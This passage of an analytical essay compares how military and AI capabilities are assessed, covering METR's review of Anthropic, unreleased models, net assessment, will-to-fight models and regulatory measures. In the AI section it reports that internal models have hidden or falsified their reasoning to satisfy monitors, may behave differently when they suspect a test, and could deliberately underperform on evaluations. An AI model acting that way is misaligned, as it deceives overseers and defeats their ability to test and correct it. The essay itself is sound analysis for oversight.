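The estimate rests mainly on the benchmarks in Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to less tidy work. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which means that the best models already get nearly everything right and further improvement hardly changes the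 score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in METR's tests of public models.

Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's explanation was that the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders would have learned the most from this material about how Anthropic turns compute into better models.

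Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. But it would have let other specialists interpret the evidence themselves, which is one way to avoid the shared error that Cohen and O'Brien found in the forecasts about Ukraine.

Two earlier episodes show why outside review is useful even when the reviewers agree with the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed because of other evidence, but found Anthropic's own case inadequate because the staff survey behind it was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR's *Review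 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public benchmarks also leave out the most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed people who say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Anonymous insiders can exaggerate, but there is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

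Leaving out internal models can hide how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. He thinks the data on internal models rule that out. He was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people, including people at METR, since the companies had been saying much the same thing publicly. Many outsiders had presumably discounted those statements because AI companies have reasons to talk up their products.

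AI companies can also run a model with more compute than the public can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that they use about 10,000 times as much as ordinary users do. If so, an outsider who tests a public model on a small budget would underestimate what its developer can do even with that same model.

The gap may widen because staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, which would remove them from public rankings. The staff doubt they can make the models safe enough to release, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

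Outsiders can also get a misleading result from a model they do have. Testers often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AISI's pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make models possible to monitor. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. A model may also suspect that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in 100 tests but suspects a test in 90 of them, only ten show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but testers can't tell whether it does from its good behaviour alone.

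Capability tests have the same problem, because a model could deliberately do badly. A poor scaffold also lowers a score. Training on material close to the benchmark raises it, a practice Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a pupil to pass an exam. A score therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a model can do.

### Which country is ahead?

Comparisons between countries often start from the best model each has produced, and by that measure the United States leads China by some months. This measure reflects the AI a country could use but leaves out how its companies, hospitals and armed forces use it. Daniels and Chang (2021) argued in *National Power After AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that AI would change both how nations create power and why they use it against each other.

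In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained most from industrial revolutions by adopting general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, rather than by dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and the skills to use them.

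The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose country A's best model could save a worker ten hours a week, but only one worker in ten uses it well. Country B's model could save seven hours, and three workers in ten use it well. The average weekly saving is 1 hour per worker in A and 2.1 in B, although A has the better model.

China and the United States both treat AI adoption as a policy concern. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents in key sectors to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes slow adoption in large organisations as a bottleneck.

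Adoption rates are easy to count, so they can mislead in the same way as chip counts or test scores. An official can report that 70 per cent of offices have an AI system without knowing whether anyone's work has improved. Officials who have to meet a target also have a reason to overcount, as Afghan commanders did on their payrolls.

Having the best model may also matter more for AI than Ding's history suggests. If the leading developers keep their strongest models and use them to speed up their own research, a few thousand people could account for much of a country's advantage, and a survey of ordinary businesses would miss them. Adoption is probably the better measure of economic strength over a decade, but the best models may matter more for abilities that only one or two companies have, such as a new level of skill at finding software vulnerabilities.

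### Military concepts and practice

The difference between owning a model and using it well is largest in the armed forces, where outsiders mostly see published plans. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The US Defense Department's reports on China describe a later concept, multi-domain precision warfare. Under this concept, Chinese forces would use networks, large amounts of data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's military system and strike them from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

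The concept shows what Chinese planners want, much as Russian manuals showed what Russian planners wanted before 2022, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese units can do. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), another CSET report, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare. The Chinese defence experts writing in them saw serious technical obstacles, including problems with military data and networks. They may have had their own reasons to stress these problems, as Marshall suspected of the Soviet tank marshal who argued against relying on rockets. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no recent combat record to check their claims against.

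American plans are just as ambitious, and easier to compare with results. In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy for an "AI-first" force. Under an earlier programme, Replicator, it promised in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by the deadline it had reportedly fielded only hundreds.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps spent several years adapting Maven, a targeting system that uses AI to help find targets in images and other data, and rebuilt its procedures around the system. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the corps could direct artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent decades with about 2,000 fewer people. Soldiers and software engineers worked side by side in repeated exercises and changed the system after each one. A buyer of the same software could not get the same result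 without that practice. But the corps developed its methods largely in exercises, so its performance against an enemy who jams its networks and attacks its headquarters is still uncertain.

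## Weighing factors that cannot be counted

Analysts who give skill and doctrine more weight can make the opposite mistake and discount equipment. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 with about 3,350 tanks. German intelligence estimated that the Red Army had about 10,000, but it had about 22,600. On 11 August General Franz Halder, the chief of the army staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

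German planners accepted poor odds because they thought the Red Army was incompetent. Stalin had purged thousands of officers since 1937, and his army had struggled against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. The planners were largely right about Soviet skill in 1941. The Red Army lost about 20,500 tanks that year, six times as many as Germany had brought. But by the end of December the Germans had failed to take Moscow, and the Red Army still had about 7,700 tanks because it had started with so many and received thousands more.

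The rough formula capability = means × use shows how a good judgement of skill can lead to a bad forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that a German tank was five times as effective as a Soviet one. The German force would then have been worth 16,750 Soviet tanks, well above the 10,000 that its planners expected but far fewer than the 22,600 that existed.

Japan's leaders had better figures than the Germans had, but disregarded those figures. In August 1941 Colonel Hideo Iwakuro, who had just returned from Washington, told them that the United States outproduced Japan by about 20 to 1 in steel and more than 100 to 1 in oil. The true ratio in steel was nearer 11 to 1. That summer a government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, replied that real wars do not follow such exercises, and that Japan had beaten Russia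 in 1905 without expecting to.

Japan's decision to go to war with the United States rested only partly on faith in Japanese spirit. An American oil embargo was draining Japan's reserves, and some leaders thought that waiting would leave Japan weaker. They also misjudged the enemy's will, hoping that Americans would tire of a Pacific war with heavy losses.

Russia made a similar misjudgment before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion* describes research by a branch of the FSB, Russia's security service, on discontent with the Ukrainian government. The FSB treated this discontent as a guide to how Ukrainians would behave in a war and ignored how an invasion would change their attitudes.

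Russian military writers believed in both subversion and precision missiles, and assumed that their effects would add up. But an attack can unite people whom subversion had divided, so the missiles may undo what subversion achieved. Russia used more than 1,100 long-range missiles to little effect in the first weeks. RUSI cautions that a similar arsenal might do more damage to a country with less territory to fall back on. Russia's leaders had trusted too much in a doctrine they had never tried against an opponent like Ukraine, rather than neglecting doctrine in favour of tanks.

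### Giving an unknown factor a range

An analyst who can't measure skill can state a plausible range for it instead of leaving it out or trusting a hunch. Suppose side A has four times as much equipment as side B, and let s be B's skill relative to A's. If capability is equipment times skill, A is stronger whenever s is less than 4.

A skill ratio can't fall below zero, and "twice as good" and "half as good" are equally large departures from equality. A log-normal distribution fits these requirements, because it treats the logarithm of the ratio as a normal, bell-shaped variable. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is the spread, then

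probability that A is stronger = Φ((ln 4 − μ) ÷ σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A spread of 1 means that the ratio has about a two-in-three chance of lying within a factor of 2.7 of its middle value in either direction.

With a spread of 1 and no expected difference in skill, μ is 0 and A is stronger with probability Φ(1.386), or about 92 per cent. If the analyst expects B to be twice as skilled, μ is ln 2 and the probability falls to about 76 per cent. If the analyst ignores skill, A's advantage looks certain. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

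| Spread of relative skill | A stronger, no expected difference | A stronger, B expected to be twice as skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (skill known exactly) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 92% |
| 1 | 92% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 68% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% |

Defending the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, President Biden compared 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops with about 75,000 Taliban, according to the Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight*. That ratio is also four to one. With a spread of 1, the same arithmetic would have given the Taliban between a one-in-twelve and a one-in-four chance. A government that saw those odds might have prepared for a collapse, even though they don't amount to a forecast of one.

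An analyst could set the spread from past cases by estimating how much of each result the difference in equipment explains and treating the remainder as a ratio of skill. Suppose that five earlier wars imply that the side with less equipment was 0.5, 0.8, 1, 2.5 and 4 times as skilled as its opponent. The logarithms of these ratios have a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.85, which gives A a 90 per cent chance of being stronger. A standard correction for having only five cases lowers that chance to about 85 per cent.

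Real cases are harder to use. Trevor Dupuy calculated from Second World War battles that German ground troops were about 20 per cent more effective than American and British ones, a small difference on this scale. Armies with less in common may differ far more. But a ratio calculated from battle results also includes the effects of luck, weather and everything else the analyst's model omits, so it tends to exaggerate how much skill varies. The analyst also has to include wars that went as expected, because a sample of famous surprises would exaggerate the variation too.

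The choice of equation still matters. Under Lanchester's square law, A's four-to-one advantage in numbers counts as sixteen to one. With a spread of 1, the probability that A is stronger is then 99.7 per cent if the analyst expects no difference in skill, or 98 per cent if the analyst thinks B is probably twice as skilled. An analyst who isn't sure which law applies should say so and give both results.

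The equipment count needs a range too. Germany undercounted Soviet tanks by 0.8 on the same logarithmic scale, nearly as large as the spread assumed here for skill. For a closed country, analysts may know the number of tanks little better than they know the skill of the crews.

### Net assessment and the office that practised it

A single probability still gives little information about where and why the two sides are fighting. Net assessment compares them in specific contingencies and covers organisation, doctrine and geography as well as forces. An analyst picks a situation, works out what each side would try to do and which forces could get there in time, then looks for differences that a table of totals would hide, such as in supply lines or in how well each side could withstand a delay.

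Egypt in 1973 shows what comparing by contingency could add. Israel's analysts had largely answered only whether Egypt could reconquer the Sinai. Whether Egypt could seize a strip within range of its own missiles and hold it was a separate question with a different answer. Comparing by contingency does not guarantee that anyone will think of the second question, since the same analysts write the list. But a reader can see which questions are on the list and propose another.

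Andrew Marshall, who had criticised tables of forces as an evasion, institutionalised this approach as the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, from October 1973 to January 2015. Before that, he had joined RAND in 1949 and worked briefly for Henry Kissinger at the National Security Council. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015), a biography of his early career, argues that he formed most of his ideas about net assessment before he entered government.

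The office's best-known success is its early warning about China. CNAS (2025) credits it with anticipating the return of great-power competition, and China's military challenge, several decades ahead. But CNAS was arguing for keeping the office, and outsiders cannot compare this success with the office's other forecasts because much of its work is secret. Schutte reports that a general who helped write China's defence white papers said his colleagues translated everything Marshall wrote, but this is evidence of influence and little evidence of accuracy.

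On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment to close. His memo, which Breaking Defense (2025) obtained, reassigned its civilian staff elsewhere in the department, returned its officers to their services and cancelled its contracts. The Pentagon's statement, reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2025), promised a plan to rebuild the office to fit the department's priorities. The office had a dozen or so staff and a research budget of about $20 million, so closing it saved little by Pentagon standards. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought politics was at least part of the motive, and cited a Pentagon post on X accusing the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax".

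Hegseth restored the office that October in a downgraded form with a smaller budget, according to *Office of Net Assessment*, a reference article that draws on Washington Post reporting. The interruption matters because the method's forecasts take decades to check, and a long-lived office can keep its old assessments and the people who remember why they were wrong. An office that depends on the approval of each new defence secretary also has more reason to avoid unwelcome comparisons.

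### Can anyone measure the will to fight?

Much of the effort to correct the forecasts for Afghanistan and Ukraine has focused on one intangible factor, the will to fight. RAND defines a military unit's will to fight as its disposition and decision to fight, act or persevere when needed. *Structuring Cultural Analyses*, a 2022 article on applying this work, describes RAND's models as structured tools for including culture in assessments of combat effectiveness.

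*Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018) presents the model for military units. Analysts using it make separate judgements about matters such as cohesion, leadership, training and support at the level of the individual soldier, the unit, the wider organisation, the state and society. The study recommended that the US Army adopt one definition of will to fight, include it in every full estimate of ground combat effectiveness, and put it into war games and simulations. Developers have since turned the model into a tabletop game with miniature soldiers, and then into a computer model.

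A companion study by McNerney, Connable and colleagues, *National Will to Fight*, examines why governments continue or stop fighting. It proposes 15 variables that analysts can adapt to different conflicts, and describes its model as exploratory. Both models work mainly as checklists. An analyst who uses one has to address leadership and training, and a reviewer can see which entries rest on evidence and which on assumption. Neither model includes a tested rule for turning the entries into a forecast.

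RAND published all this four years before the invasion of Ukraine, but in 2022 American officials still saw a gap in how they assessed will to fight. Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told Congress that March that assessing will and morale was "a very difficult analytical task" and that he had not done as well as he could have, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said at the same hearing that Vladimir Putin had underestimated Ukrainian resistance, TribLive reports. She set up a working group to find better ways of judging will to fight. The intelligence agencies also began a wider review, with Ukraine and Afghanistan as case studies, before a Senate committee wrote to ask for one, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

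In March Berrier said that he personally questioned Ukrainians' will to fight. By May he had changed his account of the error, saying that the agencies had never assessed that Ukrainians lacked that will. Senior analysts had doubted their capacity to fight, given the "correlation of forces", according to the Washington Examiner's *US officials concede errors on ‘will to fight’ in Afghanistan and Ukraine*. Both statements can be true, since the first concerned his own view and the second the agencies' formal assessments.

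Much of the evidence from the war suggests that analysts misjudged Russian infantry numbers, supply and air tactics. If so, a better theory of courage would have left most of the error in place. A will-to-fight model might have helped if they had instead misjudged the courage of Ukrainian soldiers. "Will to fight" is at risk of becoming a label for everything that a table of weapons omits, including things that someone could have counted.

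The DIA nevertheless built its own framework in 2023, mainly on RAND's work. By November 2024 it was applying the framework to China, according to Breaking Defense's *After US underestimated Ukraine, DIA developed 'will to fight' analysis* (2024). *Ukraine's Will to Fight*, a thesis, used the framework to compare Ukraine's resistance in 2014 and 2022, concentrating on government cohesion, popular support, help from allies, and military training. Choosing factors that fit two known results is much easier than choosing them in advance, so the framework's first real test will be a forecast about a force that has not yet fought.

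James Clapper, director of national intelligence under President Obama, doubts that efforts to assess will to fight can succeed. He said in The Daily Beast's *How Russia’s War Revealed a Blindspot in U.S. Intelligence* that neither intelligence nor the military "has ever succeeded in assessing" it. He advised the working group that Haines set up, and told a podcast that its members were "not having a lot of success", the Washington Examiner reported. *The Will to Fight*, a 2026 article published by Marine Corps University, also holds that no quantitative method exists for assessing will to fight.

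Clapper distinguishes secrets, facts that a spy or satellite could discover, from mysteries, which nobody knows yet. He puts will to fight among the mysteries, because soldiers themselves may not know how they will behave under fire. He thinks analysts should give a judgement but warn that it may change as soon as the two forces meet.

Three or four wars are too few to show whether a pattern in forecasting errors is reliable. The United States overrated the armies it had supported in South Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, and underrated their enemies. A rule that discounted every army trained by the United States would have improved all three forecasts. But the United States underrated Ukraine, whose troops American officers had also trained, so the same rule would have made that forecast worse.

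Clapper may also draw the category of mysteries too widely. In Afghanistan, the Taliban made deals with local forces before many of them surrendered. The Washington Examiner attributes the failure to notice these deals partly to the reduction of American troops at the front. The deals were secrets that better access might have revealed. Mark Hertling, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, said that the people who anticipated Russia's poor performance were soldiers who paid attention to training, the treatment of conscripts and the quality of sergeants. Such people are easy to remember after the event, but the factors they looked at were observable.

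### What would one expect to see?

Analysts can make a judgement about doctrine easier to check by writing down, before they look, what they would expect to see if the doctrine had changed. For each item, as with the departure of the Soviet families from Egypt in 1973, they need to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the change had happened and how likely if it had not. They then multiply their prior odds of a change by the ratio of the first estimate to the second.

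Suppose that an analyst wants to know whether an air force has learned to destroy an enemy's air defences. The probabilities are again illustrative.

| Evidence | Likely if it has learned | Likely if it has not | Effect on the odds if seen | Effect if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on the subject in its journals | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| Purchases of suitable missiles | 90% | 50% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 |
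| Large exercises that combine several types of aircraft | 80% | 20% | × 4 | × 0.25 |

The analyst finds the articles and the missiles but no such exercises. Someone who starts from even odds and counts only the articles and missiles multiplies the odds by 1.5 and 1.8, which gives a 73 per cent probability that the air force has learned. Including the absence of exercises multiplies the odds by 0.25 and lowers the probability to 40 per cent. The articles are evidence of intention and the missiles of equipment, but exercises would be the best evidence of practice.

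The calculation treats the three kinds of evidence as independent, which is only roughly true. It also assumes that collectors would have noticed a large exercise. That assumption was unsafe for Israel in 1973, because its listening devices were silent. An analyst therefore has to record how hard anyone looked for each item.

An opponent who guesses what is on the list can also exploit it, as Egypt did with its exercises at the Suez Canal. Lists work better when they include steps a deceiver would rather avoid, such as sending families home or using up scarce training ammunition. Analysts also need to add to them regularly, because an army may adopt a method the analysts have not imagined.

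### Scoring old estimates

These methods cannot improve reliably unless someone checks the results. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gave Russia a 95 per cent chance of taking Kyiv within two weeks scores 0.90, while one who said 60 per cent scores 0.36. Both expected the wrong result, but the score penalises confident errors more heavily.

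A single forecast is little evidence of an analyst's skill, so the score becomes useful over many. Suppose that the better-equipped side wins 80 out of 100 conflicts. An analyst who always calls its victory certain has an average score of 0.20, and one who always gives it an 80 per cent chance has 0.16. To do better, an analyst has to identify some of the 20 exceptions in advance. This is a fair test of whether studying doctrine helps. If it does, analysts who study it should score below the 0.16 that anyone can get from the equipment count and the historical average.

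Scoring every estimate also avoids the selection bias of postmortems. In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Mandel and the former Canadian intelligence official Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them accurate on the whole and, if anything, too cautious. Most of those forecasts were probably easier than predicting how an untested army would fight.

Wars between particular armies are rare, so analysts would also have to score smaller predictions, such as how many vehicles a brigade will keep running through an exercise or how long it will take to build a bridge. Accuracy on these is only a proxy for accuracy about a war, but an analyst who repeatedly overestimates how fast a brigade can move would learn of that tendency before a war. Agencies would also have to write forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike the statement that Russia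 could do "almost anything" militarily.

### Combining several measures of AI

AI regulators can observe their subjects far more often than military analysts can observe a war, because companies release new models every few months and testers can run them repeatedly. They also face a similar choice of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues compare possible measures by when the result can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. On that basis, they recommend that regulators never rely on training compute alone and use it, if at all, as a simple first filter for choosing which developers deserve closer attention. One reason is that any fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve.

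Capability evaluations come after the filter, followed by evidence of how people use a model and what goes wrong, and finally access to the developer's internal data. Each takes more effort to obtain than a compute figure and has its own weaknesses.

| Evidence | When it is available | Main cost | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Low, unless outsiders verify it | Leave some of the computing out of the total |
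| Capability evaluations | After training | Skilled testers and computing time | Train towards the test, or let a model underperform |
| Use and incidents | Mostly after release | Staff to collect and investigate reports | Report too little, or bury serious cases among minor ones |
| Internal data | At any stage, with access | Weeks of expert time, and rules on secrecy | Choose what reviewers see or may publish |

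Size is a poor substitute for these measures. A rule that exempted companies with few employees might miss the most important ones, since DeepSeek and even Anthropic or OpenAI can look small by headcount. It would also cover a large firm in another industry that is only trying out AI.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that a compute threshold selects 50 models, including 8 of those 10. If an evaluation recognises a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, testing only the selected models would find about 7 of the 10. Testing all 1,000 would find 9, at twenty times the cost. Testing another 50 models, chosen at random from the remaining 950, would find only 0.1 more on average.

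Reports from users are therefore a better way to find dangerous models below the threshold than random testing, because they point to particular models. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. They suggest defining reportable events narrowly at first, because overly broad definitions have swamped regulators in other fields. They also warn that people fail to report many events even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. One solution is to protect the people who report. American pilots, for example, can report safety incidents confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator.

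Someone also needs time to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably much larger. Because reports arrive after the harm has begun, they can't replace evaluations for dangers that a regulator wants to prevent from happening even once.

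The EU's law already lets officials combine some measures. When deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, they can consider the size of its data set, its test results, and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use it. A scientific panel can also alert them to a model below the compute threshold. These powers still depend on someone outside the developer obtaining the information. An earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and very few concluded that it did.

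Several measures give much better protection than one only if their errors are independent. If an evaluation misses a dangerous model one time in ten and incident reports independently miss it one time in two, both will miss it one time in twenty. But when the same developer supplies the test results, the incident reports and the internal data, a single omission can affect all of them. Four reassuring documents from one company may therefore give a regulator little more evidence than one would. Governments had the same problem when a small group of analysts supplied most of the forecasts about Ukraine.

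Ranges also help when comparing AI developers. Suppose one developer has four times the compute of another and their methods are roughly equal, with a spread of 0.5 because methods leak and companies copy them. The calculation used for the two armies then gives a 99.7 per cent probability that the first has more effective compute. If both keep their methods secret, an outsider might use a spread of 1, which lowers the probability to 92 per cent. Access to internal data would narrow the spread more than a better count of chips would.

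Outsiders can't check judgements that rest on withheld data, which was the problem with METR's redacted evidence about Anthropic. Reviewers could partly remedy this by recording a numerical forecast, such as the next model's score on a named test, and publishing it once the result is known. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but after a dozen forecasts they could judge how far to trust the reviewers.
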